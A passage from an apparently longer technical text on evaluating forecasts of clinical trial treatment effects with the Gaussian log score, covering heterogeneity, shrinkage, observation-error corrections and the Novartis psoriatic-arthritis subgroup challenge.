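Suppose a forecaster gives a new treatment an 80% chance of doing nothing and a 20% chance of an effect of 0.50. Either way, the trial's chance error has a standard deviation of 0.10. The mean of the observed effect is 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.50 = 0.10. Uncertainty about whether the treatment works adds 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.50² = 0.04 to the variance, and chance error adds 0.10² = 0.01, so the standard deviation is √0.05, or about 0.22.

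A forecaster who does not believe that the treatment effect is 0.10 may be reluctant to report that number, and may be tempted to report the likelier case, an effect of 0 with σ = 0.10.

| Report | Average score if the treatment does nothing | Average score if the effect is 0.50 | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10, with σ = 0.22 | 0.38 | −1.12 | 0.08 |
| 0, with σ = 0.10 | 0.88 | −11.62 | −1.62 |

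The tempting report scores better on average in the case that the forecaster considers 80% likely. It still loses 1.70 nats overall, because it assigns almost no probability to an effect of 0.50, which the forecaster considers 20% likely.

The honest normal report leaves out much of what the forecaster believes. Its curve gives a 28% chance that the observed effect will fall between 0.15 and 0.35, while the forecaster believes the chance is 7%. For a result above 0.40, the curve gives 9% and the forecaster believes 17%. A planner who took the curve literally would therefore overestimate the chance of a modest benefit and underestimate the chance of a large one.

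If the contest accepted densities of any shape, the forecaster could submit both peaks and expect a score of about 0.40 instead of 0.08. Requiring a normal report therefore lowers the expected score by 0.32 nats per trial. The loss formula does not include this difference because it compares normal reports only with the best normal report. Another forecaster whose belief was normal, with the same mean of 0.10 and standard deviation of 0.22, would submit the same two numbers and receive the same score on every trial. After many trials like the first forecaster's, a plot of the standardised errors would show one cluster near −0.4 and a smaller one near 1.8, but nobody could detect these clusters from the average score.

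Heavy tails cause a different problem. Suppose a forecaster's errors usually have a standard deviation of 0.10, but in one trial in twenty the standard deviation is 0.50, and the forecaster cannot tell which trials these are. The overall standard deviation is 0.148, with more than half of the variance coming from 5% of the trials. If the forecaster honestly reports σ = 0.148, the normal curve's 80% intervals will contain 91% of the results. Narrowing σ to 0.107 would bring the coverage down to 80%, but would lower the average score by 0.13 nats.

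With a belief of this kind, no single σ gives both the best expected score and the right 80% intervals. Organisers who see 91% coverage might conclude the forecaster is underconfident, even though the reported standard deviation is exactly right.

Letting forecasters submit any density would solve the problem of skewed and two-peaked beliefs, but would not fully solve the problem of tails. *Scoring Rules with Normalized Upper Order Statistics for Tail Inference* summarises proofs that no proper scoring rule can reliably separate distributions by how heavy their tails are. The probability of extreme results can fall at completely different rates in two distributions whose expected scores are as close together as we like. Wessel and colleagues found a practical version of the problem in UK wind speed forecasts, where all three types of model they tested gave miscalibrated forecasts of extreme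 winds. Adding a penalty for errors in the tail improved those forecasts but made forecasts of ordinary winds worse.

### Why the logarithm

Many other scoring rules are proper, so propriety alone does not explain why Good's 1952 proposal became a standard. The log score is also local, meaning it depends only on the density the forecast assigned to the observed result.

The statistician José Bernardo argued for locality in 1979, writing that in judging a scientist's conclusions we should consider "only the probability he attaches to a small interval containing the true value". He then proved that, under some smoothness conditions, every proper local rule is a constant multiple of the log score plus a term that depends only on the outcome.

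Suppose the score is some smooth function h(p) of the density p at the result. A forecaster who believes in the density q wants to maximize the average of h(p) under q. The total area under p must stay at one, so density added in one place has to come from another. At the best report, a little extra density must therefore change the average score by the same amount wherever it is added, so q × h′(p) is constant. If honesty is always best, this must hold when p = q, so p × h′(p) is constant too. Then h′(p) is a constant divided by p, and h(p) must be a constant multiple of log p plus another constant.

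Gneiting and Raftery consider Bernardo's case for locality open to debate. They point out that atmospheric scientists have preferred rules that give credit for probability placed close to the result. The dispute matters less for normal forecasts, though it still matters, because a normal curve can only have a high density at the result if much of its probability lies nearby. In the reading example, where the trial reported 0.20, the forecast of 0.30 with σ = 0.10 gave the result a density of 2.42. A forecast of 0.20 with σ = 0.165 would have given the same density and therefore the same log score, even though its mean was exactly right and the other forecast's mean was 0.10 too high.

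Gneiting and Raftery's 2007 paper placed the log score in a general theory. They showed that, apart from some technical conditions, a scoring rule is proper exactly when it comes from a convex function that gives an honest forecaster's expected score for each possible belief. Convexity means that a forecaster who does not know which of two situations applies can never expect to score higher, on average, than one who does.

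For the log score, this function is the negative of Shannon entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty in information theory. For a normal belief it equals −½ log(2π) − ½ − log s, so halving one's real uncertainty always raises the expected score by 0.69 nats. Each strictly proper rule has its own convex function, which determines how heavily it penalizes each kind of error. Waghmare and Ziegel point out that all these rules rank the true distribution first but can rank imperfect forecasters differently, even with unlimited data.

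## What the standard deviation must cover when the observed effect is an estimate

Because the Gaussian log score uses the observed effect, an honest σ has to cover both the forecaster's doubt about the treatment effect and the new trial's chance error. As in the assurance calculation, the two add as squares:

σ² = (doubt about the treatment effect in this trial)² + (this trial's standard error)².

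### Where the doubt comes from

A forecaster who works from past trials can split the doubt further. Past trials give only an estimate of the average effect, and the treatment effect in a new trial may differ from the average because the patients, doses or clinics differ. Researchers call this variation heterogeneity and write its standard deviation as τ. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Replication Study Results from Meta-Analyses*, show how to predict a new study's result from a meta-analysis, which pools the results of earlier studies. The variance in their standard formula is

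(error of the estimated average)² + τ² + (new study's standard error)².

The confidence interval for a meta-analysis's average effect covers only the uncertainty about that average. A forecaster who uses the average's standard error as σ therefore leaves out heterogeneity between trials and the new trial's chance error.

Suppose a past trial gave a drug to 30 patients and a placebo to another 30, and 40% of the drug group and 15% of the placebo group responded. The observed effect is 0.25, and its standard error is 0.11 by the formula for a risk difference. In a new trial with 300 patients and the same response rates, the standard error would be 0.05. Suppose also that τ is 0.05.

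With only one past trial, the estimated average is that trial's result. It can differ from the real average because of chance error and because that trial's treatment effect was unusual, so τ² enters the sum twice, once for the past trial and once for the new one. *Probabilistic forecasting of replication studies* (Pawel and Held, 2020) derives this version for predicting a repeat of a single experiment. The table also shows what happens with more past trials of the same size.

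| Past trials of 60 patients | Doubt about the new trial's treatment effect | Honest σ, new trial of 60 | Honest σ, new trial of 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.131 | 0.172 | 0.140 |
| 10 | 0.063 | 0.127 | 0.080 |
| Unlimited | 0.050 | 0.121 | 0.070 |

Adding more past trials reduces only the error in the estimated average. Heterogeneity and the new trial's chance error remain, so σ should be at least 0.070 for the larger trial and 0.121 for the smaller one.

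τ is the hardest number to supply because a single past trial contains no information about it. Pawel and Held chose a default value and checked how much the results changed with other values. *The Quantification of Replicability* (2026) instead treats heterogeneity as uncertain, an approach Pawel and Held had acknowledged would be more accurate.

### Leaving out the new trial's chance error

Forecasters can easily leave out the sampling error in the observed effect, because most people who are unsure whether a drug works are thinking only of the treatment effect itself. The larger the sampling error, the more leaving it out lowers the expected score. A forecaster with unlimited past trials who reports σ = 0.05 for the trial of 60 patients, instead of 0.121, loses 1.56 nats on average, and only 40% of results fall inside the 80% intervals. For the trial of 300 patients, the average loss is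 0.15 nats and the coverage is 64%.

This mistake lowers the scores of well-informed forecasters the most. A forecaster with only one past trial who makes the mistake on the trial of 60 reports a σ of 0.131 instead of 0.172 and loses only 0.09 nats. For a forecaster who knows the treatment effect exactly and reports a σ close to zero, the loss has no upper limit.

Organisers can reduce the problem by saying what σ should cover. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) asked AI models to predict results from the registered plans of economics studies, and told them to allow for both uncertainty about the effect and sampling variability. Where standard errors were available, Vivalt's figures imply that sampling variability made up nearly two fifths of the squared error of the most recent model, GPT-6 Astra.

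### Why the predicted effect should usually shrink

The forecaster with one past trial also has to decide where to centre the forecast. The effect that trial found, 0.25, is probably too high. A large observed effect usually reflects some good luck as well as a good treatment, and the luck will not carry over to the next trial. Statisticians call the resulting fall in the observed effect regression to the mean.

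Selecting a subgroup for its large observed effect makes the error worse. Suppose a treatment has the same effect of 0.25 in ten separate subgroups of 60 patients. The largest observed effect will average about 0.42, because the largest of ten errors averages about one and a half standard errors. An analyst who predicts 0.42 for that subgroup in a new trial will be 0.17 too high on average. Bornkamp and colleagues attribute most Novartis teams' overestimates to regression to the mean.

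Journals are also more likely to publish positive, significant results. Li and colleagues cite a comparison of 15 psychology topics in which meta-analyses gave effects nearly three times as large, on average, as later replications run in many laboratories. In one of their own test cases, infants' preference for baby talk over adult speech was 0.67 standard deviations across 34 published studies, but 0.35 in a replication in 67 laboratories.

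A forecaster can allow for this by multiplying the past effect by a shrinkage factor between zero and one. Pawel and Held use

factor = 1 − [(past standard error)² + τ²] / (past observed effect)²,

or zero if this is negative. The formula starts from a sceptical assumption that effects centre on zero, and estimates their spread from the one result available. For the past trial of 60 patients,

factor = 1 − (0.0123 + 0.0025)/0.0625 = 0.76,

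so the predicted effect falls from 0.25 to 0.19. The factor also multiplies the variance that comes from the past trial. For a new trial of 300 patients this gives

σ² = 0.76 × 0.0148 + 0.0025 + 0.0025 = 0.0162,

so σ is 0.127. Had the past trial found 0.15 with the same standard error, the factor would have been only 0.34 and the predicted effect 0.05. The weaker the past evidence, the more it shrinks.

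Shrinking towards zero is sensible for a new treatment that may do nothing, but for a subgroup of a trial in which the drug clearly worked, it makes more sense to shrink towards the effect in the whole trial.

Widening σ does not replace shrinkage. If the shrunken forecast is right, predicting 0.25 with σ = 0.140 loses 0.10 nats on average. Ignoring heterogeneity as well, and so reporting σ = 0.121, loses only slightly more, 0.12 nats.

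Pawel and Held tested both corrections on 143 replications from four projects. Their naive forecast was centred on the original result and allowed only for chance error in the two studies. The table shows how much each correction raised the average log score, in nats per study.

| Project | Studies | Shrinkage only | Heterogeneity only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experimental economics | 18 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.32 |
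| Experimental philosophy | 31 | 0.01 | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| Psychology | 73 | 0.01 | 0.36 | 0.60 |
| Social sciences | 21 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.60 |

In psychology, shrinkage alone barely changed the score, but it added 0.24 nats once σ was wide enough. The naive 95% intervals contained 67–70% of results in the psychology and social science projects, and the fully corrected intervals contained 88–95%. The psychology forecasts still failed calibration tests, and the best τ for them was well above the default.

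This kind of shrinkage uses only the strength of the past result and doesn't adjust for how heavily journals favored significant positive results. Li and colleagues therefore give extra weight to studies without such a result, by a factor that reflects how much less likely journals were to publish them. In their simulations with strong selection, uncorrected forecasts were too high for more than 70% of replications, and corrected ones for less than 55%. But the simulated forecasters knew the true strength of selection, which real forecasters have to assume.

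### The ceiling set by the standard error

Nobody can predict a trial's chance error, so the standard error limits the average score. A forecaster who knows the treatment effect exactly should report σ equal to the standard error. With response rates of 40% and 15%, the earlier formula for honest reports gives this forecaster an expected score of 0.78 nats for the trial of 60 patients and 1.59 for the trial of 300. The table compares these maximum expected scores with those of less informed but honest forecasters.

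| Doubt about the treatment effect | Expected score, 60 patients | Expected score, 300 patients |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.78 | 1.59 |
| 0.05 | 0.69 | 1.24 |
| 0.10 | 0.48 | 0.77 |

A forecaster with an uncertainty of 0.10 about the treatment effect in the larger trial expects almost the same score as someone who knows the treatment effect in the smaller one. Scores on different targets are therefore not comparable without a baseline. One option is to subtract a reference forecast's score on the same target, where the reference forecast uses the mean and spread of effects in past trials.

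A reference forecast works fairly well as a baseline for this score because errors of the same relative size lower the score by the same amount on every target. *Local scale invariance and robustness of proper scoring rules* (2019) defines this property, for small errors, as local scale invariance. But there is still less room to improve on the baseline in small trials. If the reference forecast's uncertainty about the true effect has a standard deviation of 0.10, knowing that effect exactly gives an expected lead of 0.30 nats on the trial of 60 and 0.81 on the trial of 300.

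The ceiling matters most when contestants choose their own target. At Novartis, each team proposed a subgroup of patients and predicted the treatment effect in it. The subgroups ranged from 10% to 85% of the trial's patients. The ceiling for the largest subgroup is 1.07 nats above the ceiling for the smallest if response rates are the same in both, because the largest has 8.5 times as many patients. A team that cared only about its Gaussian log score therefore had a good reason to propose a large subgroup.

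Choosing a rare outcome also raises the ceiling. If 5% of treated patients and 2% of the control group respond, the standard error with 300 patients is 0.02 and the ceiling rises to 2.44. The treatment effect is also easier to guess, since it can hardly be far from zero. Organisers can remove this advantage by assigning the targets. They can also subtract a baseline for each contestant's chosen target, which rewards choosing a target that the contestant can predict better than the reference forecast does.

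### Letting the organiser add the standard error

Organisers could instead ask only about the treatment effect. Each forecaster submits a predicted effect and a standard deviation ω for the treatment effect in the trial. When the trial reports, the organiser calculates

σ² = ω² + (reported standard error)²

and applies the usual score. *Machine Learning for Inverse Problems and Data Assimilation* (2024), a textbook, states the general result that a proper score remains proper if the scorer adds the known noise to the forecast first. For normal forecasts this is easy to see. An honest ω produces the honest σ for the observed effect, and any other ω produces a different σ, which scores worse on average.

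The main advantage is that forecasters no longer have to guess the trial's precision. Trials often recruit fewer patients than planned, and a subgroup's size may be unknown until the data arrive. At Novartis, teams could not see the characteristics of patients in the new trial, so the organisers held two test submissions and told each team the size of its subgroup.

A moderately wrong guess about the sample size does little harm, however. A forecaster with a doubt of 0.05 who expects 300 patients loses about 0.01 nats if the trial has 200, and 0.44 nats if it has only 60.

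ω is also the more useful number for planners, because assurance calculations start from the doubt about the treatment effect. A σ of 0.121 submitted for the trial of 60 already includes that trial's standard error of 0.111. A planner who treats all of it as doubt about the drug will be far too uncertain, and should first calculate √(0.121² − 0.111²) = 0.05.

But small trials give forecasters almost no incentive to report ω carefully. Suppose a forecaster's honest ω is 0.05. Claiming certainty by reporting ω = 0 lowers the expected score by 0.16 nats on the trial of 300 patients, but by only 0.01 on the trial of 60. The rule is still strictly proper, but chance error makes up so much of the variance in a small trial that leaving out a modest ω barely changes the expected score.

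The reported standard error is itself an estimate, and the same chance variation that shifts the observed effect can also change it. Suppose 12 of 30 treated patients respond in the small trial. If 2 of the 30 control patients respond, the observed effect is 0.33 and the standard error is 0.100. If 7 respond, the observed effect is 0.17 and the standard error is 0.118. If the treatment effect is 0.25, both results are off by the same amount, but the organiser would use a narrower curve for the higher one. If nobody responds in either group, the formula gives a standard error of zero. Organisers can avoid this by choosing expected response rates in advance and calculating the standard error from those rates and the number of patients, once known.

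A reported standard error also leaves out bias, because bias does not shrink as a trial adds patients. For example, patients may drop out for reasons related to the treatment, or guess which treatment they received and report their symptoms differently. A forecaster whose ω covers only uncertainty about the drug's real benefit will then be overconfident about the result. Organisers could ask forecasters to predict the effect that the same trial, with the same flaws, would find with unlimited patients. Forecasters would then have to allow for possible bias in both the predicted effect and ω.

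### Correcting the score for chance error

Including the standard error in the forecast's standard deviation does not remove the limit on the score, because the organiser still compares the forecast with a noisy result. Weather forecasters have a similar problem because their instruments are imperfect, and some statisticians have tried to estimate the score a forecast would have received against the true value.

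*Measuring forecast performance in the presence of observation error* (Ferro, 2017) shows that ordinary proper scores can favour forecasters who are worse at predicting the truth, and can hide real changes in skill when the quality of observations changes. In the trial of 60, for example, a forecaster who correctly gives a standard deviation of 0.05 for the treatment effect has an expected score of −0.87 if the organiser uses that number directly in the score. A rival who predicts the same effect but overstates the standard deviation as 0.121 has an expected score of 0.69.

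Ferro's solution is to subtract the error variance from the squared miss. For a normal forecast with standard deviation ω for the treatment effect, the corrected score is

−½ log(2π) − log ω − [(observed − predicted)² − (standard error)²] / (2ω²).

On average, the corrected score equals the score against the treatment effect itself. A forecaster with an honest ω of 0.05 expects a score of 1.58 nats on both trials, so the trial's size no longer affects the average, but it still affects the spread. For this forecaster, the standard deviation of a single corrected score is 4.2 nats on the trial of 60 and 1.4 on the trial of 300, compared with 0.7 if the organiser could observe the treatment effect.

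The correction also tempts forecasters in a contest to understate ω. When the miss is smaller than the standard error, the penalty becomes a bonus that grows without limit as ω shrinks. On the trial of 60, the forecaster with a doubt of 0.05 could claim ω = 0.01 and score about 65 if the result matched the prediction, or about −135 if the miss was 0.20. Claiming 0.01 lowers the forecaster's expected score but gives them a bonus 64% of the time, which could be enough to win a contest on a few small trials.

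*Forecast score distributions with imperfect observations* (Bessac and Naveau, 2021) proposes a less variable correction, which averages the score over the possible true values given the observation. For normal errors, this means shrinking the observation towards its mean and adding the remaining variance to the squared error. The corrected score equals the score against the truth on average, and its squared-error penalty is never negative. An earlier version, *Forecast evaluation with imperfect observations and imperfect models* (Naveau and Bessac, 2018), proves that these scores never vary more than Ferro's.

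Bessac and Naveau tried the method on 744 hourly wind speeds from a station in Wisconsin, using a published estimate of the instrument's error. A weather model's forecast distribution had an average score of −1.97 against the raw measurements and −1.81 after the correction, where higher is better. Its expected score against the true wind was −1.76. The correction also reduced the standard deviation of the individual scores from 1.52 to 1.15.

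The method requires the distribution of the truth, which the wind study took from a previously fitted model. A contest organiser would have to assume how treatment effects usually vary, which is part of what the contestants are trying to predict. If the organiser assumes an average effect of 0.10 with a standard deviation of 0.10, an observed effect of 0.25 in the trial of 60 counts as 0.17. With an assumed average of 0.20, it would count as 0.22, so which of two forecasters wins could depend on the organiser's assumption.

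## The Novartis challenge on patient subgroups

Most drug trials recruit enough patients to show whether a treatment works overall, but too few to show reliably how well it works in a particular subgroup. Sechidis, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *WATCH*, cite considerable evidence that later trials rarely confirm subgroup findings. Companies still look for them because a drug that disappoints overall may deserve another trial in the patients it helps most. In December 2021 Novartis challenged its staff to find such a subgroup and forecast how well the drug would work in it.

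### The task

Bornkamp and colleagues, who organised the contest, gave the teams anonymised records of 2,148 patients from FUTURE 2, 3, 4 and 5, four placebo-controlled trials of secukinumab in psoriatic arthritis. The records included 99 baseline variables, such as age, blood tests and questionnaire scores. Splitting each variable at a single cut-off produces 198 subgroups, and combining the splits in pairs produces more than 19,000 others, so some subgroups are bound to show large effects by luck.

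The teams had to name a subgroup in which the drug would work better than usual in a fifth trial, INVIGORATE 2. The outcome was ACR50 after 16 weeks. The EU Clinical Trials Register's *A randomized, double-blind, placebo-controlled, parallel group, phase III multicenter study* (2023) shows that this trial enrolled 381 patients and ended in May 2022, four months after the contest closed. The register posted the results a year later, so no team could look them up.

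Patients in INVIGORATE 2 received the drug by infusion into a vein, while those in the earlier FUTURE trials had injections under the skin, at three doses and on two schedules. The company expected the infusion to work about as well as the highest injected dose. Teams had to decide which of the earlier patients were the best guide, and a σ that reflected their real uncertainty had to allow for the infusion working differently.

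Each entry contained a rule of at most 100 characters defining the subgroup, a predicted risk difference, a standard deviation for that prediction and a short justification. The subgroup and the rest of the trial each needed at least ten patients on the drug and ten on placebo. Registration drew 98 people in 30 teams. By the deadline of 24 January 2022, six weeks after the start, 26 teams had submitted an entry, and 22 of the entries were complete.

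### Scoring the subgroup

The organisers ranked teams by the strength of the evidence in the INVIGORATE 2 data that the drug worked better inside their subgroup than outside it. They decided against ranking by the observed effect in the subgroup because chance errors are larger in small subgroups, so a team could propose a tiny one and hope for a lucky result.

For this they used logistic regression, which models the log odds of a response, the logarithm of p/(1 − p). Their model included the treatment, membership of the subgroup, the combination of the two, body weight and previous use of TNF-alpha inhibitors, another class of arthritis drug. The coefficient of the combination, known as the interaction, is the drug's effect inside the subgroup minus its effect outside. The first score was

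S₁ = estimated interaction / standard error of the interaction.

If teams had picked their subgroups at random, S₁ would have centred on zero. Dividing by the standard error lowers the score for a large interaction estimated from few patients.

Ordinary logistic regression fails if nobody in one of the groups responds, because the estimated log odds are then infinite. The smallest subgroup had 57 patients, so about 28 were on placebo. At the whole trial's placebo response rate of 6.3%, there was about a 16% chance that none of them would respond. The organisers therefore used Firth's method, a modified regression that keeps the estimates finite.

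Because S₁ used the log odds scale, it tended to be higher in subgroups where few placebo patients responded. Suppose 30% of patients respond on the drug and 10% on placebo. Raising the drug response to 35% or lowering the placebo response to 5% would add five points to the risk difference, but the first change would add 0.23 to the effect in log odds and the second would add 0.75. Bornkamp and colleagues tried an alternative based on the risk difference, with several adjustments for subgroup size, and found broadly similar rankings.

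### Scoring the forecast

The second score, S₂, was the Gaussian log score. The organisers took the observed effect from the same regression, which estimates the probability that each patient in the subgroup would respond on the drug and on placebo. The average difference between these two probabilities is the observed risk difference. This method adjusts the result for chance imbalances in weight and earlier treatment.

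S₂ alone would have been a poor measure of success, because a team could forecast accurately for a subgroup in which the drug worked no better than elsewhere. S₁ alone would have given teams no reason to produce the two numbers that planners need. The organisers therefore averaged the two scores, after putting them on a common scale. For S₂ the conversion was

Z₂ = (S₂ − median of all teams' S₂) / (1.4826 × MAD),

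and they calculated Z₁ from S₁ in the same way. MAD is the median absolute deviation: half the teams are closer to the median than this, and half are further away. The factor 1.4826 makes the divisor match the standard deviation when scores follow a normal distribution. The final score, Z, was the average of Z₁ and Z₂.

The organisers chose the median and the MAD because they expected some extreme scores, which can distort a mean and a standard deviation. The published scores show that with the mean and standard deviation, the divisor for S₂ would have been nearly five times as large, and the 16 best forecasts would have been within 0.4 units of each other. S₁ would then have determined most of the order at the top, and the winning team would have come third.

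Bornkamp and colleagues also tried ranking the teams separately on each score and averaging the ranks. This gave a similar top five, although judging by the published figures, the first two teams would have swapped places.

Teams received the scoring function in advance, partly for transparency and partly so that they could train their models with it. A team could hold back one FUTURE trial, make a forecast from the other three and score it exactly as the organisers would. The second-placed team did this for each trial in turn. Other teams held back random patients, about as many as INVIGORATE 2 had. Holding back random patients reflects the chance error of a new trial but not the differences between trials, so a σ based on it is likely to be too small.

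Once a team had chosen its subgroup, σ affected only S₂, so a team trying to maximise its average Z had little reason to misreport σ. However, the prizes went to the top three, and prizes based on rank can make gambling worthwhile.

### Results

The table shows the top five teams, the bottom six, and the team in 15th place. The other ten teams had Z₂ between −0.68 and 0.66.

| Place | Patients in subgroup | Z₁ (subgroup) | Z₂ (forecast) | Z (final) |
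|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 106 | 1.50 | 1.13 | 1.31 |
| 2 | 107 | 1.61 | 0.94 | 1.27 |
| 3 | 205 | 1.83 | −0.03 | 0.90 |
| 4 | 213 | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| 5 | 73 | 1.35 | 0.01 | 0.68 |
| 15 | 134 | −1.45 | 0.81 | −0.32 |
| 17 | 57 | −0.07 | −3.63 | −1.85 |
| 18 | 60 | −0.57 | −3.54 | −2.06 |
| 19 | 251 | −1.38 | −3.17 | −2.27 |
| 20 | 83 | −1.99 | −10.02 | −6.00 |
| 21 | 102 | −0.68 | −11.81 | −6.25 |
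| 22 | 68 | −0.33 | −17.16 | −8.75 |

The third-placed team had the best subgroup score but an average forecast score. The team in 15th place had the third-best forecast score and one of the worst subgroup scores. Across all 22 teams, the final score had a rank correlation of 0.87 with Z₁ and 0.74 with Z₂, so both mattered. The last team finished last because of its forecast. Its subgroup score was close to the median, and even the best subgroup score in the contest would have left it last.

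In the whole trial, 31.4% of patients on the drug and 6.3% on placebo met ACR50, a difference of 25.0 percentage points. The observed effect was larger than the whole-trial difference in 20 of the 22 subgroups. But S₁ was positive only slightly more often than expected by chance, which Bornkamp and colleagues attribute to the difference between log odds and risk differences.

No method clearly did better than the others. Teams used penalised regression, decision trees, random forests and combinations of these, and teams that used the same method applied it differently. The variables they used most often were C-reactive protein (a blood marker of inflammation), age and fatigue. The winning subgroup was quite different from those in second and third place.

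Almost every team predicted too large an effect, and the average overestimate was 34% of the observed effect. Regression to the mean could have caused this, and so could a smaller effect across the whole fifth trial. But the fifth trial's overall effect was 25.0 points, close to the 25.7 points that FUTURE 3 found for the higher dose after 24 weeks. FUTURE 3 is only one of the four earlier trials, and it measured the outcome eight weeks later than the fifth trial did, but the comparison suggests that the overestimates came mostly from the choice of subgroups.

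A simulation in *Unified implementation and comparison of Bayesian shrinkage methods for treatment effect estimation* (Wolbers, Pedrera Gómez and colleagues, 2026) shows how selection produces such errors. In one scenario, trials of 500 patients had 15 overlapping subgroups, one of which benefited much less than the rest. In each trial, the researchers picked the subgroup that appeared to benefit least. Its conventional estimate was too low by 0.13 on average, which is large next to the planned overall effect of 0.35, and the 95% intervals contained the true effect only 85% of the time. Shrinking the estimates towards the overall effect reduced the average error to 0.06 or less and raised coverage to 90–93%. The Novartis teams were looking for the largest effect instead of the smallest, so their errors were overestimates.

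The teams did not set σ large enough to account for their overestimates. If their normal forecasts had been well calibrated, about one of the 22 predicted 95% intervals would have missed the observed effect, but more did. The prediction errors were also larger in small subgroups, as expected from the standard errors. At the whole trial's response rates, the standard error is about 9 percentage points for a subgroup of 68 patients and about 4 for the largest subgroup, which had 306.

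### What the worst forecast scores mean

The best Z₂ was 1.13 and the worst three were −10.02, −11.81 and −17.16. Some of this asymmetry comes from the Gaussian log score, because a team's σ sets its maximum score and any prediction error lowers the score from there. If all 22 teams had submitted the same, correct σ and made normally distributed errors, about 12% of them, or two or three teams, would have had a Z₂ of −3.17 or lower, and about 1% would have been below −10. In the contest, six teams scored −3.17 or lower, and three of those were below −10. If the correct σ had varied between teams, the MAD would usually have been larger and such low values even rarer.

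The excess suggests that several teams made errors much larger than their σ implied. This is weaker evidence than 22 separate trials would provide, because the subgroups overlapped, so many teams were scored partly on the same patients. If the placebo patients in one popular subgroup did unusually badly or well, several teams' predictions were off in the same direction.

Vagueness alone cannot produce scores this low. Even with σ = 0.50, which is far too wide for a risk difference, a correct prediction scores −0.23. Plausible forecasts for these subgroups score around 1, so vagueness lowers the score by little more than one nat.

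A very low S₂ therefore means a large standardised error, but that can come from a small σ or from a bad prediction. Z₂ doesn't reveal which. Suppose the median S₂ was 1.0 and one unit of Z₂ was worth half a nat. The last team's S₂ would then be 1.0 − 17.16/2 = −7.58, and all of these forecasts would produce it:

| Submitted σ | Standardised error (either sign) | Size of the miss |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 4.6 | 9 points |
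| 5 points | 4.4 | 22 points |
| 10 points | 4.2 | 42 points |

The standardised error is almost the same in every row, but the likely cause differs. The last team's subgroup had 68 patients, so a miss of 9 points would be ordinary chance error, and the mistake would be claiming a σ of 2 points. A miss of 42 points would mean that the predicted effect was badly wrong. If the observed effect was 30 points, the team would have had to predict 72, which is hard to believe of a team that had seen four trials of the same drug. It is more likely that the team's σ was far too small, but we would need to know that σ to confirm this.

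The standardised error also depends on the assumed size of a unit in nats. With σ at 5 points, the error would be 3.3 if a unit were a quarter of a nat, and 6.0 if it were a whole nat. Either would be a serious failure for a forecaster who claimed normally distributed errors.

The organisers could use each team's σ and prediction error to separate the effect of the shared overestimate from the effect of standard deviations that were too small. One forecast per team would still not show whether a team is usually overconfident.

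### Limits of the design

Bornkamp and colleagues warn that they cannot tell whether the winning subgroups were the best ones, because INVIGORATE 2 was only one further trial and its subgroup results also contain chance error. The winning subgroup had 106 patients, which gives a standard error of about 7 points. If its observed effect was 35 points, a 95% interval would run from 21 to 49 points, which includes the 25.0-point effect in the whole trial.

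Every team also had to name a subgroup, even if it believed the drug worked equally well for everyone. The organisers considered letting teams submit the whole trial population, but decided against it to keep the rules simple. In retrospect, they found the option attractive.

Predicting the treatment effect in the whole population, rather than in a subgroup, would have been much easier. A team that predicted 25.7 points from FUTURE 3, with a σ of 6 points, would have had an S₂ of 1.89. A forecaster who knew the exact treatment effect in a subgroup of 68 patients could expect only about 0.99 at the same response rates. The organisers would also have needed a substitute for S₁, because there are no patients outside the whole population to compare it with.

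Later work suggests that the whole-trial effect is a useful benchmark but not always the best forecast. In simulations by Wolbers and colleagues, it was more accurate overall than conventional subgroup estimates in every scenario except one with large differences between subgroups. *Bayesian shrinkage methods for routine estimation of subgroup treatment effects* (Bornkamp, Best and colleagues, 2025) tested forecasts on three sets of real trials, fitting each model to one trial and scoring it on similar trials of the same drug. In the preliminary results, the whole-trial effect scored better than conventional subgroup estimates in one set and worse in the other two, while estimates shrunk towards the whole-trial effect scored better than either method in all three sets.

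Some participants questioned whether analysts should name subgroups at all. They suggested looking for the patient characteristics that change a drug's effect, without turning them into a rule for who belongs to a subgroup. Sechidis and colleagues, several of them at Novartis, later built a workflow similar to this. Once the analysis is planned and the data are ready, analysts run an overall test of whether the effect varies between patients, then examine which characteristics are associated with the variation. A team from several disciplines reviews the findings, and the workflow does not have to produce a subgroup.

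The organisers also considered using simulated trials, in which they would know the true effects and could test each method many times, but rejected the idea because contestants would in practice be guessing which true effects the organisers thought plausible. GMDS, a German statistical association, chose simulation for a later contest on the same problem, *Biostatistics Competition 2026* (2026). Its entrants analysed 30 simulated trials, which gives far more evidence about each method than one real trial does. But GMDS grades the estimated treatment effects by root mean squared error, so entrants get no credit for knowing how uncertain their estimates are.

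## Large misses and the limits contests put on them

The penalty for a miss grows with the square of the standardised error and has no upper limit. A miss of six predicted standard deviations lowers the score by 18 nats. The ideal forecaster in the earlier simulation led the climatological one by 0.34 nats per forecast, and at that rate it would need 53 forecasts to make up the loss.

One view is that such a large penalty is fair when a forecast claims near-certainty. Under a normal forecast, a miss of six or more standard deviations has a chance of about one in 500 million, and a team that thinks such a miss is more likely can submit a larger σ. Tripling σ lowers the score of a perfect prediction by 1.1 nats, but it turns a miss of six standard deviations into a miss of two and cuts the penalty from 18 nats to 2. The teams with the lowest scores at Novartis probably should have widened their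 forecasts.

The opposing view is that the contest, rather than the forecaster, sets the shape of a forecast's tails, because it supplies the normal curve. A forecaster who thinks something strange happens in one trial in a hundred cannot express that with only a mean and a standard deviation. Nobody has tested the one-in-500-million figure, since that would take billions of forecasts.

A data error can give an accurate forecast a very low score. Suppose a forecaster predicts an effect of 0.20 with σ = 0.05, and the true effect is 0.20, but an analyst swaps the labels of the two groups and reports −0.20. The standardised error is −8, the penalty is 32 nats, and the score is −29.9. A rival who predicted no effect, with σ = 0.20, scores 0.19 and leads by 30 nats.

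The forecaster could have allowed for swapped labels by reporting a larger σ. If 1% of reports have them, the σ that accounts for this risk is 0.064 rather than 0.05, and ignoring the risk lowers the expected score by 0.07 nats. But even a forecaster who allowed for the error loses 19 nats when it happens. In most small contests it never happens, and the forecaster who ignored it does better. The severe penalty is easier to defend when forecasters could have avoided it by stating their doubts than when they could not choose the tail under the reporting format. Organisers can soften the penalty in several ways, but some of them change which report scores best.

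### Limits on σ and on the error

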